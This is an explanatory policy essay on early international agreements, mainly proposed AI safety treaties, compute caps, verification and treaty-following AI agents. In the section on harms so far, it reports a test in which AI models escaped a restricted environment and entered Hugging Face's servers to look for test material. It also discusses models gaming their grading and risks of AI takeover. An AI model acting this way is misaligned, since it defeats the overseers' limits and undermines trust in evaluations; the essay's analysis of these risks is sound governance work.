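In November 1996, six weeks before the copyright treaties, governments adopted the London Protocol against dumping waste at sea. Some companies later proposed fertilising the ocean with iron to feed plankton, which would absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the sea floor when they died. In 2008 the protocol's members agreed in a non-binding resolution that countries could permit research on this but should not permit deployment (Columbia Law School, *International Governance of mCDR*, 2025). In 2012 a private company nonetheless put about 100 tonnes of iron-rich material into the sea off western Canada.

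The members adopted an amendment in October 2013 to make the distinction binding. The amendment's preamble refers to "widespread, long-lasting or severe impacts" (Centre for International Law, *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol*, 2013), which echoes the 1977 convention. An annex lists the techniques that the amendment controls. Ocean fertilisation is currently the only one, but members could add others.

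The amendment would take effect sixty days after two-thirds of the protocol's members accepted it, PortNews (2013) reported. The protocol then had 43 members, so 29 acceptances would have been enough. By 2024 it had 55 members, according to the IMO's *46th Consultative Meeting of Contracting Parties to the London Convention* (2024), so the requirement had risen to 37. Only nine countries had accepted the amendment by 2025, according to the IMO's *Marine geoengineering*. OSPAR, the body that protects the north-east Atlantic, gives the same number in its *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) and confirms that the amendment is still not in force.

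The London Protocol can be changed quickly through its annexes, because changes to an annex need no ratification. In 2006 its members altered an annex to allow the storage of carbon dioxide under the seabed, and this took effect about three months later. The 2013 amendment has taken longer because it added a new article, which must be ratified.

OSPAR counts more than fifty start-ups worldwide that want to use the sea to remove carbon dioxide, roughly twice as many as in 2020, and some sell carbon credits in advance. Under the amendment's rules for research, nobody should profit directly from an experiment. In 2025 the members were still discussing what this means, according to the IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, which also mentions a plan to obtain more ratifications. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy*, published in October 2026, proposes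 a new authority under the law of the sea instead. Germany and the Netherlands have already written controls into national law.

### How much depends on timing

Governments seem to accept limits more easily before anyone depends on the technology. The balloon declaration is the best evidence, because the same countries considered almost the same rule twice in eight years, and several changed their minds once they had useful aircraft. The 1899 agenda also included a ban on submarines, which France was already building, and that proposal failed. Low dependence was one of the conditions that helped in Geneva in 1996, and these cases suggest it also helps outside copyright.

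Governments can agree to restrict a technology even when many companies depend on it. They did so with CFCs, helped by gradual limits and the prospect of substitutes. Agreements can also stall when few people depend on the technology. Hardly anyone earned a living from ocean fertilisation in 2013, but few governments have ratified the amendment, perhaps because ministers have little reason to spend time on a threat that nobody feels yet.

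A country that is behind in a technology may also object to an early limit, even if it has nothing yet to give up. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. This was about as early as a nuclear agreement could come. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead, according to research reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025).

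### Why the absence of harm proves little

No government is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit or attacked an enemy with an artificial earthquake, but this is weak evidence that the treaties banning these acts worked. Orbiting warheads had military drawbacks in any case, and nobody knows how to cause an earthquake that would be useful as a weapon. States will comply with a ban on something they don't want to do or can't do, whether or not the ban influences them.

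Marine geoengineering offers a comparison, because large-scale ocean fertilisation still has not happened even though the binding amendment never took effect. If the amendment had entered into force in 2015, its supporters could now cite the absence of large-scale fertilisation as proof of success. The comparison is imperfect because the non-binding resolutions, the national laws and the lack of a reliable way to make money from fertilisation may have discouraged some projects.

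The laser protocol is more likely to have changed behaviour, because working devices existed and the US Army cancelled its own in the same month that governments adopted the ban. But the army might have cancelled it because of bad publicity alone.

Researchers can test the effect of the ozone treaties in a way they cannot for the copyright treaties. They know the chemistry, can measure CFCs in the atmosphere, and can calculate what would have happened if production had continued. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* cites an estimate that the treaties prevented 63 million cases of cataracts. The exact number depends on a model of a world without the treaties, but the fall in CFCs has been measured and closely follows the treaties' limits.

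### The attempts that leave no treaty

Treaty databases mostly cover negotiations that succeeded. A proposal that fails in committee has no entry and seldom has a published history. The conditions that seem to produce early agreements may therefore have been just as common when talks failed.

The problem also affects people who draft new agreements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, If Anyone Builds It's proposed treaty against artificial superintelligence, cites as precedents the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the Washington Naval Treaty and the START treaty on long-range missiles. Governments concluded all four, and each dealt with weapons that already existed. They are useful models for inspection and counting rules, but poor evidence of how often governments agree before a weapon exists.

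Researchers have studied some failed attempts at agreement. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several discuss the Baruch Plan at length, usually as a warning. But the plan is famous because it concerned the atomic bomb and went before the United Nations. Historians rarely study less dramatic failures, such as the 1996 database treaty.

One partial remedy is to start from a conference's agenda, which lists proposals before anyone knows whether they will be adopted. The 1899 agenda included the balloon ban, a freeze on military budgets and a ban on new kinds of firearms. The conference adopted the balloon ban but reduced the other two to non-binding wishes for further study. The 1996 Geneva conference adopted two of its three draft treaties. Agendas still omit proposals that governments considered too hopeless to raise, so this method probably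 makes early agreement look easier than it is.

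## Whether an early AI safety agreement is feasible

At the end of 2026, no international agreement in force limits how powerful an AI system a country's companies or armed forces may build. Governments have signed one broad treaty on AI, set up several bodies to discuss the subject and made some political promises.

| Agreement | Who takes part | What it binds them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | 21 signatories, including the United States and the European Union but not China | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, once it takes effect |
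| UN scientific panel and annual dialogue, 2025 | Open to all UN members | Nothing; the panel reports on the evidence |
| Summit declarations since 2023 | Varies; the United States and China both signed the first | Nothing in law |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | A political promise to talk |
| US–China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Both governments | A political promise to keep humans involved |

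### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted its AI convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention covers the whole life of an AI system, from design to decommissioning (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Parties must manage risks, offer people legal remedies and consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses. But the convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to work that protects their national security.

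Private companies build most advanced AI, and the convention lets each member either apply its principles to these companies or address the risks by other suitable measures. Norway chose to apply the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act, according to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. As with Article 11 of the WCT, governments could accept the same text while planning different laws.

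The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but no other party had done so by 23 October. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect at least three months after that, according to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It therefore cannot take effect before February 2027. The WCT also started slowly, taking five years to collect thirty members.

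### What the United States and China have promised

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for handling incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that the White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council used "AI". The quoted sentences don't define an incident or commit either government to reporting one. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

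Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This wording leaves "major" and "involved" undefined, so an officer who approves a computer's plan after ten seconds is arguably involved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had also agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety.

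Neither the US nor the Chinese government has proposed a limit on AI development. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi has said it must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Bessent argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American labs to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

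China's position is clearer in an essay that Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published on 16 November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance") (青原 [Qing Yuan], 2026) warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that such systems might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan wants firm red lines and continued human control, but also wants each country to choose its own form of regulation, and objects to export controls and to "small circles" of countries that make rules outside the United Nations. The essay doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything, but it makes it harder to argue that only Western researchers take loss of control seriously.

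### The harms so far

Some of the harms that an AI agreement might address, such as fraud and hacking, have already appeared, so an agreement on them would no longer be anticipatory. Qing Yuan cites faked recordings of politicians and AI-assisted attacks in 2026 on water and electricity systems in several unnamed cities. The United Nations University (UNU) cites a count in which AI safety incidents rose by more than 55% in 2025, though such counts can also rise because people report more incidents.

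Loss of control has appeared only on a small scale. In July 2026, researchers were testing the hacking skills of two OpenAI models. They had relaxed some safeguards but blocked direct access to the internet. The models broke through this restriction and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, apparently because they inferred that it held material about the test. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?") (钟言 [Zhong Yan], 2026) compared them to an exam candidate who leaves the room to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

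Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. He worries that training rewards high scores rather than helpfulness, and that models are learning to game the grading. The July incident fits this account, since the models were trying to get a better result. But they were pursuing the task that people had given them, and the incident does not show that an AI system would try to take power.

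Experts disagree about how likely AI is to escape control completely. In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics, put the chance at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who expect a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan reports both views and sides with those who consider the risk real.

Negotiators today have more evidence than those in Geneva did, including a case of models breaking out of a test. But they could still mistake the early form of the harm for its final one. A treaty based on the July incident might concentrate on securing test environments, which would help little if the main danger came from systems that companies had deliberately released.

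### A treaty that pauses development on a finding of danger

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 for such agreements. Most would start with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which special duties apply to a model. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, but more of it generally makes models more capable, and governments can trace it because few companies make the chips.

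The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The lowest would cover models weaker than GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Some proposals would let only an international laboratory build models above a second, higher threshold, or would forbid development above a third. The draft treaty against artificial superintelligence from *If Anyone Builds It* is one of these stricter proposals.

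Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty instead, under which training a model above the threshold triggers scrutiny, and development pauses only if the risk is found to be unacceptable. Suppose a company plans to train such a model on rented computers. The firm that owns the computers must know who its customer is and report how much computation the customer uses. A public AI safety institute tests the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings, while accredited private auditors check the company's security and risk management. If the institute concludes that the risk is unacceptable, the government must ensure that development pauses. Other governments can look for undeclared projects through customs records, energy use and inspections.

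The treaty would ideally apply to both military and civilian systems, and the United States and China would have to join for it to work. Unlike the WCT's rule on film rental, it would let governments act before harm occurred. It would also assign specific bodies to look for danger, as the Vienna Convention did for the ozone layer.

The proposal depends heavily on tests that researchers do not yet know how to make reliable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in a question's wording can alter a model's results, and that no test can cover every dangerous situation. They also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For instance, a model that can answer biology questions may not be able to help an amateur build a weapon.

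The treaty also doesn't settle what happens when an institute can't tell whether a model is acceptably safe. The institute is supposed to be convinced that the model is safe enough, but the duty to pause arises only if it determines that the model is not. Because the tests are so uncertain, an institute might often be unable to reach either conclusion, and whether training continues in those cases matters more than most of the treaty's other terms.

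The most revealing tests may require security clearance and access that only an institute in the developer's own country has. China would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues suggest international inspections to reduce suspicion, but an inspector who sees enough to judge a model may also see enough to help a competitor copy it.

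### The five conditions of 1996

The negotiators of the WIPO treaties had an existing forum, strong sponsors and low costs. Few companies depended on the practice the treaties restricted, and the wording was vague. Most of these conditions hold less well for AI.

AI has many international forums, but none has WIPO's combination of a mandate to write binding rules, established committees and a conference date. Qing Yuan criticizes the UN, regional bodies, summits and industry groups for working in parallel with little coordination. China has added another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in 2026. The American and Chinese leaders meet often, and their fourth meeting of the year is planned for mid-December in Miami. These meetings give their officials deadlines, but an agreement between the two governments on AI limits might not create rules for any other country.

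A binding limit on how powerful AI systems may become has no sponsor comparable to the United States and the European Union, which backed the WIPO treaties in 1996. The EU has ratified the Council of Europe convention, but most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese. China is promoting international governance but is not proposing a common rule on how powerful systems may become. The United States has the most influence over the leading companies but has shown little interest in a treaty.

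An AI agreement would burden governments much more than the copyright treaties did. A government that joined the conditional treaty would have to monitor its data centres, admit outside inspectors and perhaps suspend a project it considered vital to its economy or its armed forces. For countries that are behind, a threshold set now could make the leaders' advantage permanent, which was the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Supporters of a treaty could offer the other countries a share of the benefits, but those countries would have to believe that the offer would last.

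The fourth condition is also only weakly met, because many companies and users already depend on AI. But they depend on current systems, and a limit on building AI far more capable than people would take away expected profits rather than a service anyone uses now. Such a limit would therefore be easier to agree on than a restriction on today's chatbots. It would still be harder to agree on than the 1996 treaties were, because investors have already paid for data centres in the hope of those profits.

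Vague wording is as easy to write now as it was in Geneva, and it helped the Council of Europe convention attract signatories from several continents. It is less useful in an agreement on dangerous AI. Countries can tolerate differences in each other's laws on digital locks, but if one country interprets "adequate" safety loosely, a dangerous model built there could harm all the others.

### Who wants the rules and who could break them

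Film, music and software companies lobbied for the 1996 rules, which restricted other people. An AI agreement would restrict the companies that know most about the technology and have the most money to spend on opposing it. However, support for international action within the AI industry makes this difference smaller. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and senior scientists from Google and OpenAI.

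The signatories asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate limit. They may also have commercial reasons to prefer common rules, as DuPont did with CFCs. For example, a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings deserve attention but should not become "cover for entrenching US labs". A threshold that only large companies can afford to comply with might entrench those labs.

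The agreements differ more sharply in how they can be enforced. A record company has a strong reason to look for its songs online, and it can sue the owner of a website where it finds them. No private party has a comparable right over the safety of an AI system. A company that secretly trains a forbidden model may harm no identifiable person until the model is used, and its government may be helping it. Other states therefore have to check for violations themselves, with whatever access their rival allows.

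Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing, such as satellite images of data centres. Inspections are harder to arrange. Devices built into chips still need research and might require companies to replace or modify chips already in use. All these methods work best while a few companies supply the world's chips. American export controls have encouraged China to develop its own, which could eventually leave the United States knowing less about how much computing power China has.

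The gains from cheating are also larger for AI than for copyright. A country that fails to enforce copyright gets cheaper films and music, and foreign studios lose some income. A country that secretly builds a much more capable AI might gain a decisive military or economic advantage. Let *G* be what a government gains if it cheats successfully, *C* what it loses if the others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. A government gains on average by cheating if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pC*, or equivalently if *p* is less than *G*/(*G* + *C*). A 10% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain is a tenth of the loss, but the chance must be above 91% if the gain is ten times the loss. The other governments also have to discover the breach before the new system makes their penalties ineffective.

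These numbers are only illustrative, and they apply only if the cheating government could control what it built. If Christiano is right, it might not be able to, and the gain from cheating could be negative. Two governments that both believed this would need much less inspection, because neither would want to cheat. But if one of them agreed with LeCun, it would expect a large gain from cheating and little danger. Whether a treaty could hold therefore depends partly on what governments believe about loss of control, and shared evidence about the danger could help an agreement as much as better inspections.

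### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes another way to reduce the need for inspections. States increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and may come to rely on them for military planning, intelligence and trade. A treaty-following agent would generally follow its government's instructions but refuse any that violated a designated treaty. If other governments could confirm that a state's agents worked this way, they would not have to watch everything the state did with them.

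Suppose two governments agree not to attack each other's electricity networks. An officer tells an AI agent to prepare such an attack, and the agent checks the order against the treaty and declines. It would still help the officer defend their own country's network. The treaty would no longer depend only on the officer's restraint or the other side's ability to trace the attack afterwards.

For this to work, the agents must understand a treaty well enough to apply it to situations its drafters never described. The article considers having them follow the interpretation rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or having the treaty supply special rules and a tribunal to settle disputes. Developers must also ensure that the agents refuse to violate the treaty even when a government pressures them or another program tries to trick them. Foreign inspectors must be able to tell that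 the agents in use are the ones they examined.

The history of copyright suggests that an AI safety agreement would be difficult to interpret. Two American appeals courts read section 1201 of the DMCA in opposite ways, and both had good arguments. AI agents trained in Washington and Beijing might each read the same clause in their own government's favour. A tribunal could settle some of these disputes, but perhaps only after the agents had acted.

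Reliability is the greater problem for now. In the July incident, models got around a restriction their developers had set, in a test the developers were watching. A treaty's restrictions would apply to systems whose owners might want those restrictions to fail. A government could also cheat by secretly using a few ordinary agents. *Treaty-Following AI* makes its proposal conditional on solving such problems, and it covers only agents that states deploy, leaving private companies' agents for later. The idea could strengthen an agreement that the parties already want to keep, but they would still need to find secret data centres.

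### Binding early, waiting for evidence, or building trust first

The best argument for binding governments early is that they may not get a chance to learn from the harm. Music piracy cost the record industry a great deal, but the industry survived and governments could study the damage. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026) summarises a report according to which the most extreme AI risks are too irreversible for governments to learn from them afterwards. Companies and armies will also depend more on advanced AI each year, so limits will probably become harder to accept.

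The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers human extinction a serious possibility, makes a more modest version of this case in its *Summary* (2026). It wants governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development everywhere, without first agreeing that a halt is needed. Building it could take years, and a government that doubts the danger might still want the option. But an off switch requires most of the monitoring that makes a treaty difficult, and states may suspect that whoever controls it will use it against them.

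People who would rather wait can point to the mixed record of the 1996 forecasts, such as the one about digital locks. A rule on AI could also restrict the wrong thing, for example if companies found ways to build dangerous systems with much less computation. But waiting makes sense only if someone is collecting evidence. Scholefield and colleagues recognise that the public may react only after concrete harm, and recommend requiring incident reports from companies now. These reports would help both governments that favour an early treaty and those that want more proof.

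Supporters of starting with informal diplomacy accept that rivals who distrust each other cannot begin with inspections. Qing Yuan proposes cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. An article in China Daily recommends starting with technical safety standards because every country needs them, and cites civil aviation as an example. Such work costs little and can continue while governments argue about other issues. The ozone treaties also began with research and shared information.

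Cooperation on flood warnings, however, would teach American and Chinese officials little about how to check a training run. Standards for testing models and a working incident channel would be more useful, because a later treaty would need both. They are also feasible, because the two governments have already agreed to open the channel and neither has to give up a weapon or a product to use it. A treaty that could stop a leading company's project is not feasible on the terms the two governments accept today. It could become feasible if both came to fear their own systems as much as each other's, but they would then need tests and monitoring that take years to develop.

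## How the duties in an AI agreement could be worded

If the American and Chinese governments decided to limit AI development, they would need a text that both could apply in the same way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI drafted one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote fifteen articles with commentary, while accepting that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt them. The draft has the same main thresholds as the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, but the two differ on who makes the decisions.

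### What the November 2025 draft would require

Article I forbids members to develop artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector therefore has to prove only that someone exceeded a limit.

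The main limits are compute thresholds, measured in arithmetic operations. The agreement prohibits training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must report the training run in advance, open its code and data to an international technical body, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10²², a developer needs no permission. Models that already exist when the agreement takes effect may receive up to 10²³ operations of further training. Governments cannot recall the many existing models that are public, but they can try to stop people from greatly improving them.

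These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

Inspectors can count operations only if they know where the chips are. The draft measures computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Within 120 days, members must place every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this size partly by calculating how long it would take to break the rules with such a cluster. Running at half their top speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, the largest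 known data centre, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could in principle reach 10²⁴ in about eleven minutes.

Occasional visits to such a site would prove little, so the draft requires continuous monitoring. Methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared computations to see whether the results match. If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, the owner must switch the chips off.

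The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers do more with the computation they are allowed. The restrictions cover more efficient training of general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. Officials would class each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under supervision. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

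Members can also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of approval. But approval requires the consensus of an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets either country block an inspection of its own territory. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It*, a majority of a fifteen-member council decides, so no single country has a veto.

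### Guesses, annexes and missing definitions

Scher and colleagues warn that many of their numbers "should still be treated only as guesses". They put the numbers in the articles to make the draft feel concrete, and suggest a real agreement might keep them elsewhere. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, leaves the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

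The draft leaves other details to annexes that nobody has written. These would define "AI chip" more precisely, list the equipment used to make one, and explain how officials would monitor a training run or certify that a chip had been destroyed. So the limit of 16 H100s is less exact than it looks, because governments would first have to agree on which chips count towards it.

Even the word "operation" needs a definition, because chips can calculate at different precisions. The draft counts the total number of operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the count by changing the precision.

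Its definition of training has a larger gap. It covers computation that adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Running an existing model to produce training material for a new one does not adjust any parameters, so on a literal reading that computation does not count. Yet using this material can greatly reduce the training the new model needs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example, DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. Officials could keep this technique off the approved list, but the list applies only above 10²² operations.

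### A number, a result or a process

Negotiators can word a duty as a numerical limit, a required result or a required process. A numerical limit might ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. A required result might be "adequate" safeguards, much as the WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT) requires "adequate" legal protection for digital locks. A required process might oblige a developer to assess a model, report the findings and admit inspectors.

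| Type of duty | Who decides whether a country complies | How it ages | How national laws could differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Whoever counts the operations; a rival with access to the chips can check | It permits more capable models as training becomes more efficient | Little on the limit, more on what counts as training |
| Result | A national regulator or court, unless the treaty sets up a tribunal | The words stay usable, but their meaning changes with tests and politics | Widely, with every country claiming to comply |
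| Process | Inspectors can confirm that each step took place; someone must still judge the findings | The steps can last, but the tests need replacing | On who assesses the model, how thoroughly, and who may refuse permission |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to define the duty by a result, limiting what a trained model can do. They chose a numerical limit instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. For medium-sized training runs, they added a process in which officials may examine intermediate copies of the model and order a pause.

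People can complete every step of a required process without achieving its purpose. An online service could keep its safe harbour under the DMCA by removing each song when asked, while its users kept uploading others. An AI developer could file a careful report on a dangerous model and then release it, unless somebody had the power to refuse permission.

The wording also determines whether developers can proceed if officials do nothing, for example because their agency is overworked. Under the November 2025 draft, a medium-sized run cannot begin until both inspectors approve it in writing. Under the version from *If Anyone Builds It*, a run counts as approved if officials do not respond within thirty days, although they may extend the period.

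### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same computation to train. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* operations permits a model that would have needed *C* × *gᵗ* operations at signing. The draft's commentary uses a factor of three, so after two years the draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations would permit a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ at signing.

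That factor comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only the first stage of training. Several newer estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then fitted the equation

capability = *k* × ln(computation) + *b*

where *k* measures how much extra computation helps and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 1.77, and *e* raised to that power is about 6. The required computation therefore fell roughly sixfold each year. The answer depends heavily on *k*, however, and the three families gave values from about 4 to about 20.

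Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a higher best guess, a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. Scher had also revised the draft's figure a month after the draft appeared. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation. The yearly factor was 16 or 60, depending on how Scher combined the trends, and Scher expected about 20 over the next year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimated a factor of only 1.6 with data and model size held fixed.

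| Estimate | Yearly factor | What a cap of 10²⁴ permits after two years, in operations at signing | Cap needed after two years to keep the original limit on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 10²⁶ | 10²² |
| MIRI | 20 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²¹ |

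At a factor of 10, the cap would have to fall within two years to 10²², the level below which the draft requires no approval. At a factor of three, it would have to fall that far in a little over four years. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could then spend about a week training a model as capable as the best one the draft allowed at signing. The limit on cluster size would therefore need to shrink along with the cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 two years later, even at the slower rate.

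These calculations may overstate how fast a cap would loosen, because the draft agreement would itself slow progress by restricting much of the research that makes training more efficient. Past efficiency gains may also have depended on growing computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If new methods help mostly at larger scales, developers working under a cap would gain less from them, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* suggests. But the 2025 paper's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the proposed cap, and better training data may explain much of the progress. The draft does allow officials to change its thresholds, and these estimates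 suggest they would need to do so often.

A clause based on results would not loosen as training became more efficient. Suppose a treaty forbade training any model that could substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. Two years after signing, a company proposes a training run of 5 × 10²³ operations. A numerical cap set above that figure would allow the run even if training had become a hundred times as efficient. The results clause would forbid it if the model could give an amateur that help, but would allow a much larger model that could not.

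Someone has to decide before anyone knows what the model can do. An American regulator might accept the company's forecast while a Chinese regulator rejects it. Testing the finished model would settle more of the argument, but perhaps too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that nobody can yet prove to another government that every copy of a model is gone. A model that takes 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte of storage.

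### Open wording between rivals

The WCT's open wording on digital locks helped it win signatures but let national lobbies determine much of what it meant. Copyright owners pressed for laws stricter than the treaty required. A duty to provide "adequate" AI safeguards would probably also win signatures and leave much of its meaning to lobbies, but Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because they choose leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI. A government under this pressure could pass a weak law and still call its safeguards adequate.

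We cannot conclude from the history of one copyright treaty that exact wording would prevent this. Companies could instead lobby over the number, the definition of a chip or the list of approved techniques, much as lobbyists shaped the detailed American rules on digital locks. Countries may also all refuse to sign an exact text.

A more serious objection to vague duties is that rivals cannot verify compliance with them. If the United States declares its safeguards adequate, China has nothing to measure. Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps as a way to avoid disputes over wording, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Barnett adds that governments will probably restrain themselves for long only if they are confident that their rivals are doing the same.

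This is a strong argument against relying on a results clause alone. But a numerical limit lets rivals check only the quantity it covers. An inspector could confirm that a run used 9 × 10²³ operations and still not know whether the model was dangerous. The draft's research limits are also vaguely worded. They apply to work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and two governments that disagree about the danger will interpret those words differently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that work on a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, which foreign intelligence services could easily miss.

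Rivals can verify fairly well whether a process was followed, such as whether a report arrived, whether inspectors got in and whether training stopped when they ordered a pause. The most workable text would probably use a numerical threshold to decide which training runs need scrutiny, a process to produce evidence about them, and a result as the standard for stopping one. It would also have to settle what happens when inspectors disagree about whether a run meets that standard. In the November 2025 draft, a refusal by either the American or the Chinese inspector stops the run. This settles disagreements but lets each government hold up its rival's harmless research.

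### Protecting safety research in the text

The dispute over section 1201 in 2024 showed that people who test AI for harmful behaviour may fear a law written for a different purpose. The November 2025 draft could hinder such work more directly. Suppose a team trains a model to deceive, using 5 × 10²² operations, to find out whether its tests can detect such a model. The team would need approval from both inspectors and could use only listed techniques. Because the experiment is designed to produce "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", officials who saw them could also pause the run.

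Another team might study how a government could cheat by splitting a large training run among many small, hidden clusters. The findings would help inspectors, but the researchers would have to develop methods that the draft restricts.

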